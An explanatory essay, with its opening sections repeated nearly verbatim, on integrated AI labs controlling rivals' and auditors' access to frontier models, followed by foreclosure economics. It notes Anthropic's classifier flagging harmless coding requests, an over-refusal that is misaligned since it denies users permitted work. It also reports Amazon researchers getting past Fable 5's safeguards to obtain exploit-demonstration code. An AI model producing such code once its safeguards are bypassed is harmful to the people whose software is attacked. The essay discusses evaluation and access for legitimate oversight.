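# Can AI labs that own both models and products deny rivals and safety auditors access?

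## Who controls access to a frontier model, and who needs it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the best performance of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to one year behind the leader. A small number of companies train such models, and several of them also sell products that run on them. OpenAI sells the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and Anthropic sells the chatbot Claude and the coding tool Claude Code. Such a company, called an integrated lab, develops the model, controls who may use it, and sells its own products built on it.

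Other people want to use the same models to build competing products or to test them for dangerous behaviour. A few train their own models and want to know how well a competitor's safeguards work. Economists describe the risk to people building competing products as vertical foreclosure, in which a supplier uses its control of an input to restrict competition in the market for products that need it. This theory is about buyers and sellers, so it doesn't describe the position of most safety testers.

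### What the developer keeps

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings, so most questions about access depend on who has a copy.

*Antitrust & AI supply chains*, by Stucke and Ezrachi, describes the industry as a stack of layers: chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers, then model developers, then the hosts that make models available, then the applications that people use. Supplying the model is upstream, and supplying products built on it is downstream. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a market in which the largest technology companies work on several layers, whereas no firm would work on more than one in the competitive market they use as a benchmark.

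A deployer is a company that puts a model into a product. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer only if it trains a model or significantly extends a model's capabilities, and many companies do neither. A rival deployer is one whose product competes with the lab's own.

Most deployers reach a frontier model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt to the developer's servers and receive the model's answer. The customer never receives the code, the training data or the weights, as Stucke and Ezrachi point out, but does send its own data to the developer. Because the developer keeps the model, it can, within the limits of its contracts, close an account, change the price, or switch the model behind the API.

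Cloud resale adds another company in between. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms. One might expect this to put some distance between customer and developer, and for a while it did. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform, prompts and answers for every earlier model stayed inside AWS and the developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, came on other terms. AWS told customers that they had to opt into data sharing before they could call the model at all. The security researcher Chris Farris complained that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". (By July Anthropic was describing the data it retained from Bedrock customers as staying in AWS.)

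Three days after the launch, Bedrock customers lost all access to the model. The US government had issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and asked AWS to do the same. A contract with a reseller did not protect customers' access, and in this case the developer did not have final control either, since it was following an order it publicly disagreed with.

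With an open-weight release, others can download the model's weights and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer still sets the licence terms, can withhold other material (often the training data), and decides how to release its next model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, ranging from documentation for a closed API to weights that a deployer can modify directly. Alibaba's Qwen models are at the open end of that range. By August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 derivatives of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Alibaba still charges deployers who want it to host the models.

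Developers also change whether they release model weights. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed but added two open-weight models, called gpt-oss. A deployer that built on Llama still has its copy but has no right to Muse Spark.

### One request, from the editor to the lab

Cursor is a code editor with AI features. It competes with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code but runs partly on those companies' models, so it is the standard example of a rival deployer. For example, a programmer can choose an Anthropic model in Cursor and ask it why a test keeps failing.

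The editor gathers context, such as files the programmer looked at recently, the conversation so far and relevant pieces of code. According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of its security documentation, this context goes first to Cursor's own servers, which run on AWS, and then to whichever company runs the model. Even when programmers enter their own API key from a lab, their requests still pass through Cursor's servers, because Cursor builds the final prompt there, as its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains. Cursor may also send background jobs such as summarising to OpenAI or Anthropic whichever model the programmer picked, so it depends on those labs more than its menu of models suggests.

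A lab can first refuse access through its contract, before anyone sends a prompt. On August 28, 2026, after the rocket company SpaceX had acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would wind down its supply of models to Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI relies on a clause that allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. It proposed to end access on November 12 and said Cursor would get no new models before then. A lab can also limit its most capable model to customers it has chosen, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

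A customer with a contract in force still faces a rate limit, which caps how much it may send in a given time. For a coding tool, the cap determines how many programmers it can serve at once. Labs also ration their own users. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, subscribers on most of Anthropic's plans could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. Because computing capacity is scarce, a slow or capped service is weak evidence by itself that a lab is deliberately denying access.

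The request next goes through classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect it and decide whether the main model should answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds requests about building cutting-edge AI to the list, and reports that Fable 5 can be set to refuse such requests outright instead of handing them over. Anthropic tells users when a switch happens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the newest classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which could easily affect our programmer with the failing test.

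A request that passes the classifiers still runs on a particular version of the model, and the customer mostly has to trust the lab about which one. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom test models professionally, say one practical obstacle in their work is that overloaded providers substitute weaker or quantised models without saying so. (A quantised model stores its weights at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run and sometimes less accurate.) They add that outsiders have limited ability to detect these substitutions.

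Last, the lab can keep a record of its customers' traffic. In April 2026 Cursor listed agreements under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI retained none of its data. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a category called Covered Models, for which it retains data for at least 30 days by default on every platform. Zed, another code editor, told its users in *AI Privacy* that it could not opt out on their behalf and that using their own API key would make no difference. Anthropic says it keeps the data to detect misuse that only shows up across many requests, and that it does not train on it. I see no reason to doubt this, but a rival deployer is in an odder position than a bank or a hospital, because the company keeping its traffic also sells a competing product.

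## Who controls access to a frontier model, and who needs it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the best performance of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the leader. A few companies train such models, and several also sell finished products that run on them. OpenAI sells the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and Anthropic sells the chatbot Claude and the coding tool Claude Code. An integrated lab is a company that develops a frontier model, controls who may use it, and sells its own products built on it.

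Other people want to use the same models. Some build competing products on them, some test them for dangerous behaviour, and a few train their own models and want to know how well a competitor's safeguards hold up. The economic theory of vertical foreclosure covers the builders of competing products. Vertical foreclosure occurs when a supplier uses its control of an input to restrict competition in the market for products that need it. The theory usually doesn't cover safety testers because most of them are neither buyers nor sellers.

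### What the developer keeps

Training a model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings, so most questions about access depend on who has a copy.

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe the industry as a stack of layers. Chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers come first, followed by model developers, the hosts that make models available, and the applications people use. Supplying a model is upstream, and supplying products built on it is downstream. Stucke and Ezrachi observe that the largest technology companies work on several layers, whereas no firm works on more than one in the hypothetical competitive market they use as a benchmark.

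A deployer is a company that puts a model into a product, and a rival deployer is one whose product competes with the lab's own. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer only if it trains a model or significantly extends a model's capabilities, and many companies do neither.

Most deployers reach a frontier model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. Stucke and Ezrachi point out that the customer sends its own data to the developer but never receives the model's code, training data or weights. The developer can therefore close an account, change the price, or replace the model behind the API, within the limits of its contracts.

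Cloud resale adds another company in between. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms. One might expect this to put some distance between customer and developer, and for a while it did. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform, prompts and answers for every earlier model stayed inside AWS and the developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, came on other terms. AWS told customers that they had to opt into data sharing before they could call the model at all. The security researcher Chris Farris complained that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". (By July Anthropic was describing the data retained from Bedrock customers as staying in AWS.)

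Three days after the launch, Bedrock customers lost all access to Fable 5. The US government had issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and asked AWS to revoke access too. A contract with a reseller did not protect customers, and in this case the developer did not have final control over access either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that the company disagreed with the order it was carrying out.

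Once a developer posts a model's weights for download, others can run the model on their own machines and the developer cannot recall the copies. Its licence terms still apply, and it can still withhold whatever it did not publish (often the training data) and decide how to release its next model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, ranging from documentation for a closed API to weights that a deployer can modify directly. Alibaba's Qwen models are at the open end of that range. By August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 derivatives of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Alibaba still charges deployers who want it to host the models.

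Developers also change their policies on releasing weights. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed but added some open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. A deployer that built on Llama still has its copy but has no right to access Muse Spark.

### One request, from the editor to the lab

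Cursor is a code editor with AI features. It runs partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and competes with those labs' own coding products, Codex and Claude Code. Suppose a programmer chooses an Anthropic model in Cursor and asks why a test keeps failing.

The editor gathers context such as recently viewed files, the conversation so far and relevant pieces of code. According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese version of its security documentation, this bundle goes first to Cursor's servers, which run on AWS, and then to whichever company runs the model. Programmers who have their own account with a lab can enter their own API key, but their requests still pass through Cursor's servers. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* explains that this is because Cursor builds the final prompt there. Cursor may also send background jobs such as summarising to OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of which model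 the programmer picked, so it depends on those labs more than its menu of models suggests.

A lab's first chance to refuse access is in the contract, before anyone uses the model. On August 28, 2026, after the rocket company SpaceX had acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would wind down its supply of models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites a contract term that gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on November 12 and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime. A lab can also offer its most capable model only to customers it has chosen, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

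Even with a contract in force, a customer faces a rate limit, which caps how much it may send in a given time. For a coding tool, the cap limits how many programmers it can serve at once. Labs ration their own users too, so a tight cap is weak evidence of hostility to a rival. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, subscribers on most of Anthropic's paid plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week.

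Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then inspect the request and decide whether the main model should answer. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds requests about building cutting-edge AI to the list. Anthropic notifies users when a switch happens. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its newest classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, such as the programmer's work on the failing test.

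Once a request clears the classifiers, the customer largely has to take the lab's word for which version of the model handles it. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that test models, say one practical obstacle is that overloaded providers swap in weaker or quantised models without disclosing it. (A quantised model stores its weights at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run and sometimes less accurate.) They add that outsiders have only a limited ability to detect this.

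A lab can also retain the data that rivals send to its models. In April 2026 Cursor listed agreements under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI retained none of the data it sent in its privacy modes. With Fable 5, Anthropic then introduced a category called Covered Models, which has a default minimum retention of 30 days on every platform. Zed, another code editor, told its users in *AI Privacy* that it could not opt out and that using their own API key would make no difference. Anthropic said it retains the data to detect misuse that only shows up across many requests, and that it does not train on it. Even so, a rival deployer is in an odder position than a bank or a hospital, because the company holding its data also sells the competing product.

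Anthropic relaxed that rule within three months. It talked to more than 100 enterprise customers, many of whom could not easily use a model on those terms, and in September it let eligible ones use the next version, Fable 5.1, with no retention. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that a later system will store the monitoring data in cloud accounts that the customers control. Fable 5.1 remains a Covered Model, with extra retention, review and access policies wherever a customer buys it, according to AWS (2026). Large customers can evidently bargain over these terms, but it is less clear that a small rival deployer could.

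### Four requests for access

People who argue about "access" to a model often mean different things by it, partly because access varies in depth. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal scores, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's weights and its activations, the signals inside the model as it works. Definitions differ slightly. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box.

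A rival deployer that wants to buy the model is in most respects an ordinary customer. It wants API access with enough capacity, at an acceptable price, and new models when other customers get them. If the lab agrees, it earns a fee on every request but may lose a subscriber to its own product for each one the rival wins. It also risks distillation, in which the rival uses the model's outputs to train its own. OpenAI said it left Cursor because it distrusted the new owner, after Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI, the AI lab that is now part of SpaceX, had broken OpenAI's terms. If the lab refuses, the deployer loses the model and possibly some of its staff's expertise. They have learned one model family's strengths and failure modes, and Xu and colleagues argue that such knowledge may not carry over fully to another.

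The same deployer may want its own product audited for safety, perhaps because a hospital or a government agency won't buy it otherwise. The deployer has its logs, its prompts and the records of what its software agents did, but it lacks the model's weights and training data. (*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this position grey-box, which is another use of the word.) So the deployer, or the auditor it hires, has to ask the lab for evidence about the underlying model, a version that stays fixed during the test, and permission to send hostile prompts that would otherwise trigger the lab's classifiers. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on, though their own scheme leaves out companies that only deploy models. The lab would be giving confidential information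 to someone paid by a competitor, and helping that competitor earn a credential that wins contracts. But the lab also has a reason to help, since a competitor that wins the contract keeps buying the model.

An independent evaluator works outside the lab and sells no competing product. Examples include the non-profits METR and Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues divide what evaluators ask for into access to the model, information about it, and time. Granting these requests carries risks for the lab. An evaluator with word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, one who works for several labs may carry know-how between them, and an alarming result may become public. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar precautions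 from other industries can probably deal with most of these problems. They do not list losing customers among them. The lab may also benefit. Before Fable 5's launch, government bodies and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic cited the results when it defended the model in June.

A competing lab that wants to test the model may need only API access and permission to probe. The model's owner then faces every risk that an evaluator brings, from a company with a motive to exploit it. Amazon is the nearest example, though an imperfect one, because it trains its own models but also resells Anthropic's and has invested billions in the company. Its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government,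 and the export-control order followed. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, Anthropic lost a flagship product for nearly three weeks after a competitor's staff reported a minor finding. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Amazon intended this, and the two companies are now working with Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. A lab might still hesitate to give a less friendly competitor the same access.

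With closed weights, all these requests depend on servers and records that the lab controls or can have switched off. A lab that can refuse to sell to a rival deployer therefore seems to have the technical means to turn away the rival's auditor, the independent evaluator and the competing lab. Whether it has that much control in practice depends on whether exclusion would serve its interests in each case, what the law and its own commitments allow, and what the excluded party can do instead. Cursor, refused by OpenAI, can send its programmers' requests to Anthropic or Google, but an evaluator cannot learn whether an OpenAI model is dangerous by testing one of Google's.

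## Vertical foreclosure and the dispute over why a supplier would refuse to sell

A lab that cuts off a rival deployer loses that deployer's fees. Economists have long studied whether such a refusal can still raise the supplier's total profit, mostly in telephone networks, cable television and other industries where a company supplies its own competitors.

### What counts as foreclosure

In *A Primer on Foreclosure*, Rey and Tirole (2006) note that the usual definition of foreclosure requires a dominant supplier, an essential good, and an aim of extending the supplier's monopoly from that good (the bottleneck) into a neighbouring market. A good is essential if users who are refused it cannot cheaply duplicate it. Antitrust authorities have treated a harbour, a railway bridge, a local telephone network and an operating system as essential. Rey and Tirole's working definition leaves out the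 aim and requires only that the firm restricts output in the second market, so foreclosure can occur even if rivals there shrink but stay in the market.

Foreclosure is total when the supplier refuses to sell, or asks a price so high that it amounts to refusal, and partial when it sells on worse terms. Before 1984, for example, the major US airlines owned the computer systems on which travel agents booked flights. Smaller competing airlines reportedly paid a lot for access and got poor positions on the screen, and most agents did not look far down the list. *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2018) also lists lower quality, late delivery and the margin squeeze, in which the supplier charges so much for the input, and so little for its own finished product, that a rival cannot make money. *Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli, Motta and Calcagno, 2018) counts computer code and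 databases as inputs, so a model behind an API could qualify.

Predation and tying resemble vertical foreclosure. A predatory firm loses money now, typically by selling too cheaply, so that its rivals leave and it can recover the loss later. In most theories of vertical foreclosure, the supplier makes no such sacrifice because its profit rises straight away. In tying, a firm requires customers who want one of its products to take another as well. One US company, for example, bundled its own salt with its salt-dispensing machine. A firm that ties products sells the bottleneck good directly to final users, whereas in vertical foreclosure the firm sells it to companies that compete with it.

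A supplier may also cut off a customer for breaking a contract, such as by not paying or by reselling access without permission. One test for distinguishing this from foreclosure is whether a supplier with no downstream product would have done the same. The answer is often unclear because a supplier can have a real grievance against a customer and also welcome the chance to weaken a competitor.

### One monopoly profit

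In the 1950s and 1960s the US Department of Justice blocked several vertical mergers (those between a supplier and a buyer) on the ground that they would lead to foreclosure. Scholars of the Chicago School, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, then argued that foreclosure made no business sense. According to *Vertical Integration, Market Foreclosure, and Consumer Welfare in the Cable Television Industry* (Chipty, 2001), the department dropped the foreclosure principle from its merger guidelines of 1982 and 1984. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) quotes the Chicago position from Posner and Frank Easterbrook: "there is only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production."

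Suppose users will pay 100 for a finished product. The supplier's own division spends 30 turning the input into that product, and a rival spends 20. The cost of making the input is the same either way, so we can leave it out. If the supplier excludes the rival and serves users itself, it earns 70. If it sells the input to the rival for 80, it earns 80 and the rival breaks even. The supplier collects the 10 that the rival saves, so it should welcome a more efficient competitor. A rival with costs of 40 could pay no more than 60 for the input, so the supplier would earn more by serving users itself. Users would be no worse off, because they pay 100 in both cases.

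The argument assumes that the supplier is the only source of the input and can set its price freely, and that each finished unit uses a fixed amount of the input, so that a charge on the input earns as much as a charge on the final product. It also assumes that the rival can't keep any margin beyond its costs, and that selling today won't change who competes with the supplier tomorrow. When all of this holds, the supplier gains nothing by excluding a rival at least as efficient as itself. It may even lose more than the example suggests, since rivals often make a different product. If users would pay 110 for the rival's version, the input is worth 90 to the rival.

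Fumagalli, Motta and Calcagno accept that in most cases a supplier of this kind could exclude its rivals but would have no economic reason to. Much of the later literature looks for exceptions, and each exception depends on dropping one of the argument's premises.

The simplest reason is a cap on the price of the input. If a regulator holds the price at 60, the supplier earns 60 by selling to the rival and 70 by excluding it. Since a regulator that sets the price will usually require the sale as well, the supplier has to exclude the rival less openly. Rey and Tirole note that controls on access prices can lead a network owner to delay connecting its competitors or to give them a poor connection.

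Imperfect competition downstream can have a similar effect. If the rival faces little competition and holds out for a margin of 15, it offers 65, and the supplier prefers its own 70. This exception is limited, because any price between 70 and 80 would leave both companies better off than no deal. If they know each other's costs, they should be able to agree on one. They may not if the supplier has to guess the rival's costs or charge every customer the same price.

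The third exception arises when refusing to sell lowers the supplier's profit now but protects it later. In Fumagalli and Motta's model, an efficient rival wants to enter the downstream market this year, and an efficient new supplier may enter upstream next year. The incumbent would earn more this year by selling to the rival. But if the rival survives, it can buy from the new supplier, and the incumbent will face strong competitors at both levels. By refusing to sell, the incumbent can deprive the rival of the revenue it needs to cover its entry costs. The new supplier then has no independent buyer, so it may stay out or have to sell through the incumbent, which takes part of its profit. In the example, refusing costs the incumbent 10 per unit this year. If competition at both levels would reduce its earnings to 40 next year, and refusing keeps them at 70, then refusing is more profitable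 overall. This version of foreclosure is close to predation, because the incumbent gives up profit first in order to weaken competition later.

A customer that plans to make the input itself, such as a deployer training its own model, would be both of those entrants at once. A lab might be especially keen to exclude such a customer, but Fumagalli and Motta find that doing so is harder. A company entering at both levels takes into account that each half of its business makes the other more profitable, so it will sometimes enter where two separate companies would give up.

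### The commitment problem

Hart and Tirole accept that there is only one monopoly profit, but they argue that a supplier with several customers may be unable to collect it.

Suppose a product's price is 100 minus the number of units sold, and nobody has any costs. A monopolist selling Q units earns Q × (100 − Q). It earns the most, 2,500, by selling 50 units at a price of 50.

Now suppose the monopolist makes only the input and sells it to two competing companies. It would like to sell each of them 25 units for 1,250. But once the second buyer has agreed, the supplier can privately offer the first more than 25. Because the second buyer already has 25 units, the first buyer's revenue from q units is q × (75 − q), which is highest at 37.5 units. That revenue is 1,406 instead of 1,250, so the supplier can charge the first buyer more. The second buyer has paid 1,250 for units that now sell for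 only 938.

The second buyer anticipates this and will refuse to pay 1,250. The price it will accept depends on how much it expects the supplier to sell to the other buyer. The deals are believable only if neither can be privately improved, so each buyer's quantity must be the best response to the other's: q = (100 − q)/2, or 33.3 units each. Together they sell 66.7 units at a price of 33.3, and the supplier collects 2,222, which is 278 less than the 2,500 it could collect if it could credibly promise to limit its sales.

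More buyers make this worse. The supplier collects 1,875 with three buyers and 826 with ten. Rey and Tirole compare the supplier to a patent holder who cannot promise to stop issuing licences, or a franchise chain whose franchisees fear that another branch will open next door. On this theory, a supplier gains most from exclusion where its customers compete most fiercely.

If the supplier buys one of the two companies, each unit it sells to the other lowers the price its own division can charge. It therefore supplies 50 units to its own division, cuts the other company off, and earns 2,500 again. Final users now pay 50 instead of 33.3. The supplier gains 278, while the value users get from the product, minus what they pay for it, falls by 972.

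The result depends on what buyers know and believe. If both contracts are public, or if each buyer assumes that the other received the same offer, the supplier can sell 25 units to each and has no reason to exclude anyone. The lower figure of 2,222 comes from assuming that a buyer who gets an unexpected offer does not change its belief about what its competitor was offered. Rey and Tirole think this assumption is more plausible when a supplier produces to order and deals in secret. They also describe an experiment by Martin and colleagues (2001), in which people played the game with public offers, secret offers, and an integrated supplier. The theory predicts higher output under secret offers than in the other two versions, and this happened often but not always. The players' beliefs varied a great deal and tended to fall between the two assumptions.

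The supplier can sometimes sign an exclusive contract with one buyer instead, and in the simplest version of the model the result is the same. But Hart and Tirole point out that a buyer may struggle to check what the supplier ships to others without controlling the supplier's warehouses and trucks, and that courts have been hostile to some exclusive contracts. A deployer would have at least as much trouble checking how much computing capacity a lab sells to everyone else.

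The example so far assumes that the cut-off company has no other supplier. If a second, less efficient supplier can make the input for 20 a unit, the first supplier no longer gains by refusing to sell after it integrates, because its rival would buy from the second. In Hart and Tirole's analysis, it instead sells the rival the amount the rival would have bought from the second supplier, at a very slightly lower price. With the numbers used here, the rival gets 20 units instead of 33.3, and its profit falls from 544 to 400. The price to users rises from 33.3 to 40. These effects are smaller when the alternative supplier is better. Cursor can replace one lab's model with another's, so this version is probably closer to its position than the one in which it loses everything. This version predicts that an integrated lab would keep selling to rivals on worse terms, which is harder to observe than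 a refusal.

### Raising rivals' costs

A supplier may be able to profit from foreclosure even if it has no monopoly to protect. Salop and Scheffman proposed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain by making its competitors' inputs more expensive. Their *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) lists the advantages of this over predatory pricing: the threat is credible, the victim need not leave the market, and the firm does not necessarily need market power in the classical sense. *Exclusion and Antitrust* cites the aluminium producer Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors, even though Alcoa was not buying electricity from those utilities.

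Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) applied the idea to vertical mergers. Suppose two equally good suppliers compete so hard that the input sells at cost, which is again zero. Their two customers sell 33.3 units each and earn 1,111 each. One supplier then merges with one customer and stops selling to the other. The remaining supplier now has a captive buyer and raises its price, to 25 if demand is as before. The captive buyer's sales fall by half to 16.7 units, and its profit drops to 278. The merged company's downstream profit rises to 1,736, and users pay 41.7 instead of 33.3. The remaining supplier also gains, which may be why it would not complain.

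Rey and Tirole point out that two conditions have to hold. First, the merged company must be able to commit to staying out of the input market. Once the price reaches 25, it could offer the captive buyer a slightly lower price and take nearly all of the other supplier's revenue of 417. If everyone expects it to do this, the price never reaches 25. Second, the remaining supplier must charge by the unit. If it charged a large fixed fee and supplied each unit at cost, the captive buyer would be poorer but would have no reason to sell less, and the merged company would gain nothing. Later economists did without the commitment condition in some settings but kept the unit price.

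Some lawyers and economists also resisted the theory because they worried it would protect inefficient companies. Liebeler, responding to a version by Krattenmaker and Salop, stressed that US courts had come to require proof of harm to competition and no longer accepted harm to a competitor as enough. Both harms occur in the example. But a company can also lose business to an integrated competitor because that competitor has become cheaper, which benefits users.

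### Double mark-ups

Integration can lower prices even if nobody works more efficiently. Suppose the product's price is again 100 minus the quantity sold, with no costs, but a monopoly supplier now charges a simple price per unit to a monopoly retailer, which sells to users. The supplier's best price is 50. The retailer treats that 50 as a cost, adds its own margin, and sells 25 units at 75. The supplier earns 1,250 and the retailer 625, for a total of 1,875. If the two merge, the second mark-up disappears. They sell 50 units at 50 and earn 2,500, so both the company and its customers are better off.

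The merged company sells 50 units at 50 and earns 2,500 in both models, but integration raises the price from 33.3 in the commitment problem and lowers it from 75 in the double mark-up problem. The models differ in the number of buyers and in the contracts. Hart and Tirole allow a supplier to combine a fixed fee with a low unit price, which removes the double mark-up without a merger, so removing it does not count as a benefit of integration in their model. People who expect foreclosure and people who expect lower prices are therefore often disagreeing about how companies in the industry pay each other.

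Because of the same effect, a rival's loss of customers does not by itself show that an integrated lab treated it unfairly. The lab's own coding tool does not have to pay the lab's profit margin on each request, and a rival's tool does. If the lab's tool is cheaper as a result, the rival will lose customers even if the lab treats it fairly.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have tested these theories most often on American cable television, where for many years each town usually had one cable company and some of those companies owned channels. Chipty studied 1,919 local cable systems in 1991. The cable companies controlled the route to viewers and could deny it to competing channels, whereas a lab controls an input.

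Cable operators with stakes in channels were less likely to carry those channels' rivals. Two operators, TCI and Comcast, part-owned the shopping channel QVC. Of all the systems in the sample, 28 per cent carried the rival Home Shopping Network, but only 6 per cent of TCI's and Comcast's did. Operators that owned premium film channels were about 15 percentage points less likely to carry American Movie Classics, a competing channel in the basic package. They did not systematically leave out other kinds of channel, so a shortage of room is an unlikely explanation.

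Chipty then estimated the average household's monthly benefit from cable, after subtracting what it paid. This was $1.58 where the operator owned no channels, $1.96 where it owned basic channels, and $2.00 where it owned premium ones. The differences are not statistically significant, so the cautious reading is that viewers of integrated operators were no worse off. These operators' different packages and prices seem to have made up for the missing channels. However, Chipty notes that keeping a channel out of TCI's large territory could weaken it everywhere, and the Home Shopping Network filed for bankruptcy within about a year. If a channel shrinks or closes nationally, viewers in every kind of market lose it, so comparing markets will not reveal the harm.

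*The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers a closer parallel, in which some cable companies own regional sports channels. These channels show local teams' games, and satellite companies need them to compete with cable. Cable companies that owned channels could withhold them from rivals, but US "program access rules" required them to supply the channels, with exceptions. Crawford and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate how viewers choose and how companies bargain, then simulated what would happen if a distributor owned each of 26 sports channels.

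Without effective access rules, the integrated companies denied rivals the channel in 4 of the 26 cases. In the other 22 they kept selling, but charged fees that were 18 per cent higher on average. They tended to refuse entirely where the cable company already had more than roughly 85 per cent of the households it could serve. With the rules in force, integration reduced cable prices by 1.2 per cent, largely by removing a double mark-up, and more households got the channel.

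Even without the rules, integration produced an average net gain of about 38 cents per household per month. In the four markets with outright refusal, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Crawford and colleagues caution that their model leaves out investment. If satellite companies spent less on improving their service because cable companies owned the sports channels, the long-run result could be worse. That omission seems especially important for AI products, which change much faster than television packages.

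Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, found that removing a double mark-up can itself raise some prices. In 2009 and 2010 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought many of the bottling companies that turned their concentrate into drinks. Some of these bottlers also produced Dr Pepper and related brands, whose owner stayed independent. The mergers covered only parts of the country, so Luco and Marshall could use shop prices from 2007 to 2012 to compare the same drink in affected and unaffected places. They also compared different drinks within the same shop.

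Prices of the Dr Pepper company's drinks rose by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent where an integrated bottler made them. Prices of Coca-Cola and PepsiCo drinks fell by 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, though some of those estimates are too noisy to rely on. This was probably because the bottlers now earned more on each Coke or Pepsi, and so had a motive to steer shoppers away from Dr Pepper. Luco and Marshall note that nobody withheld an input. The nearest case in AI would be a product that offers several labs' models and belongs to the owner of one of those labs, as Cursor now does. Such a product could favour its owner's model without refusing to carry the others.

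Hortacsu and Syverson, in *Cementing Relationships*, found little sign of foreclosure in cement and ready-mixed concrete over several decades. Prices fell and quantities rose as markets became more integrated, which they attribute to more productive companies being the ones that integrated. A single industry may be unusual, however, and Boehm and Sonntag (2019), in *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure*, studied many industries, using records of which large companies bought from which between 2003 and 2016. In an ordinary year, about 22 per cent of these relationships ended. A relationship was about 18 percentage points more likely to end when the supplier merged with a competitor of its customer than when it merged with another customer that was not a competitor. Of the 199 relationships in which the supplier merged with a competitor of its customer, 102 ended.

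Deals that were rumoured or announced but never completed had no such effect, so the merger itself probably matters. The effect was also stronger where the supplier had few competitors, as foreclosure theory predicts. But the data do not include prices or show which side ended the relationship. In their 2021 published version, Boehm and Sonntag describe foreclosure as one of several possible explanations. They also found that customers' sales fell substantially after such a merger, but less if the customer already had another supplier.

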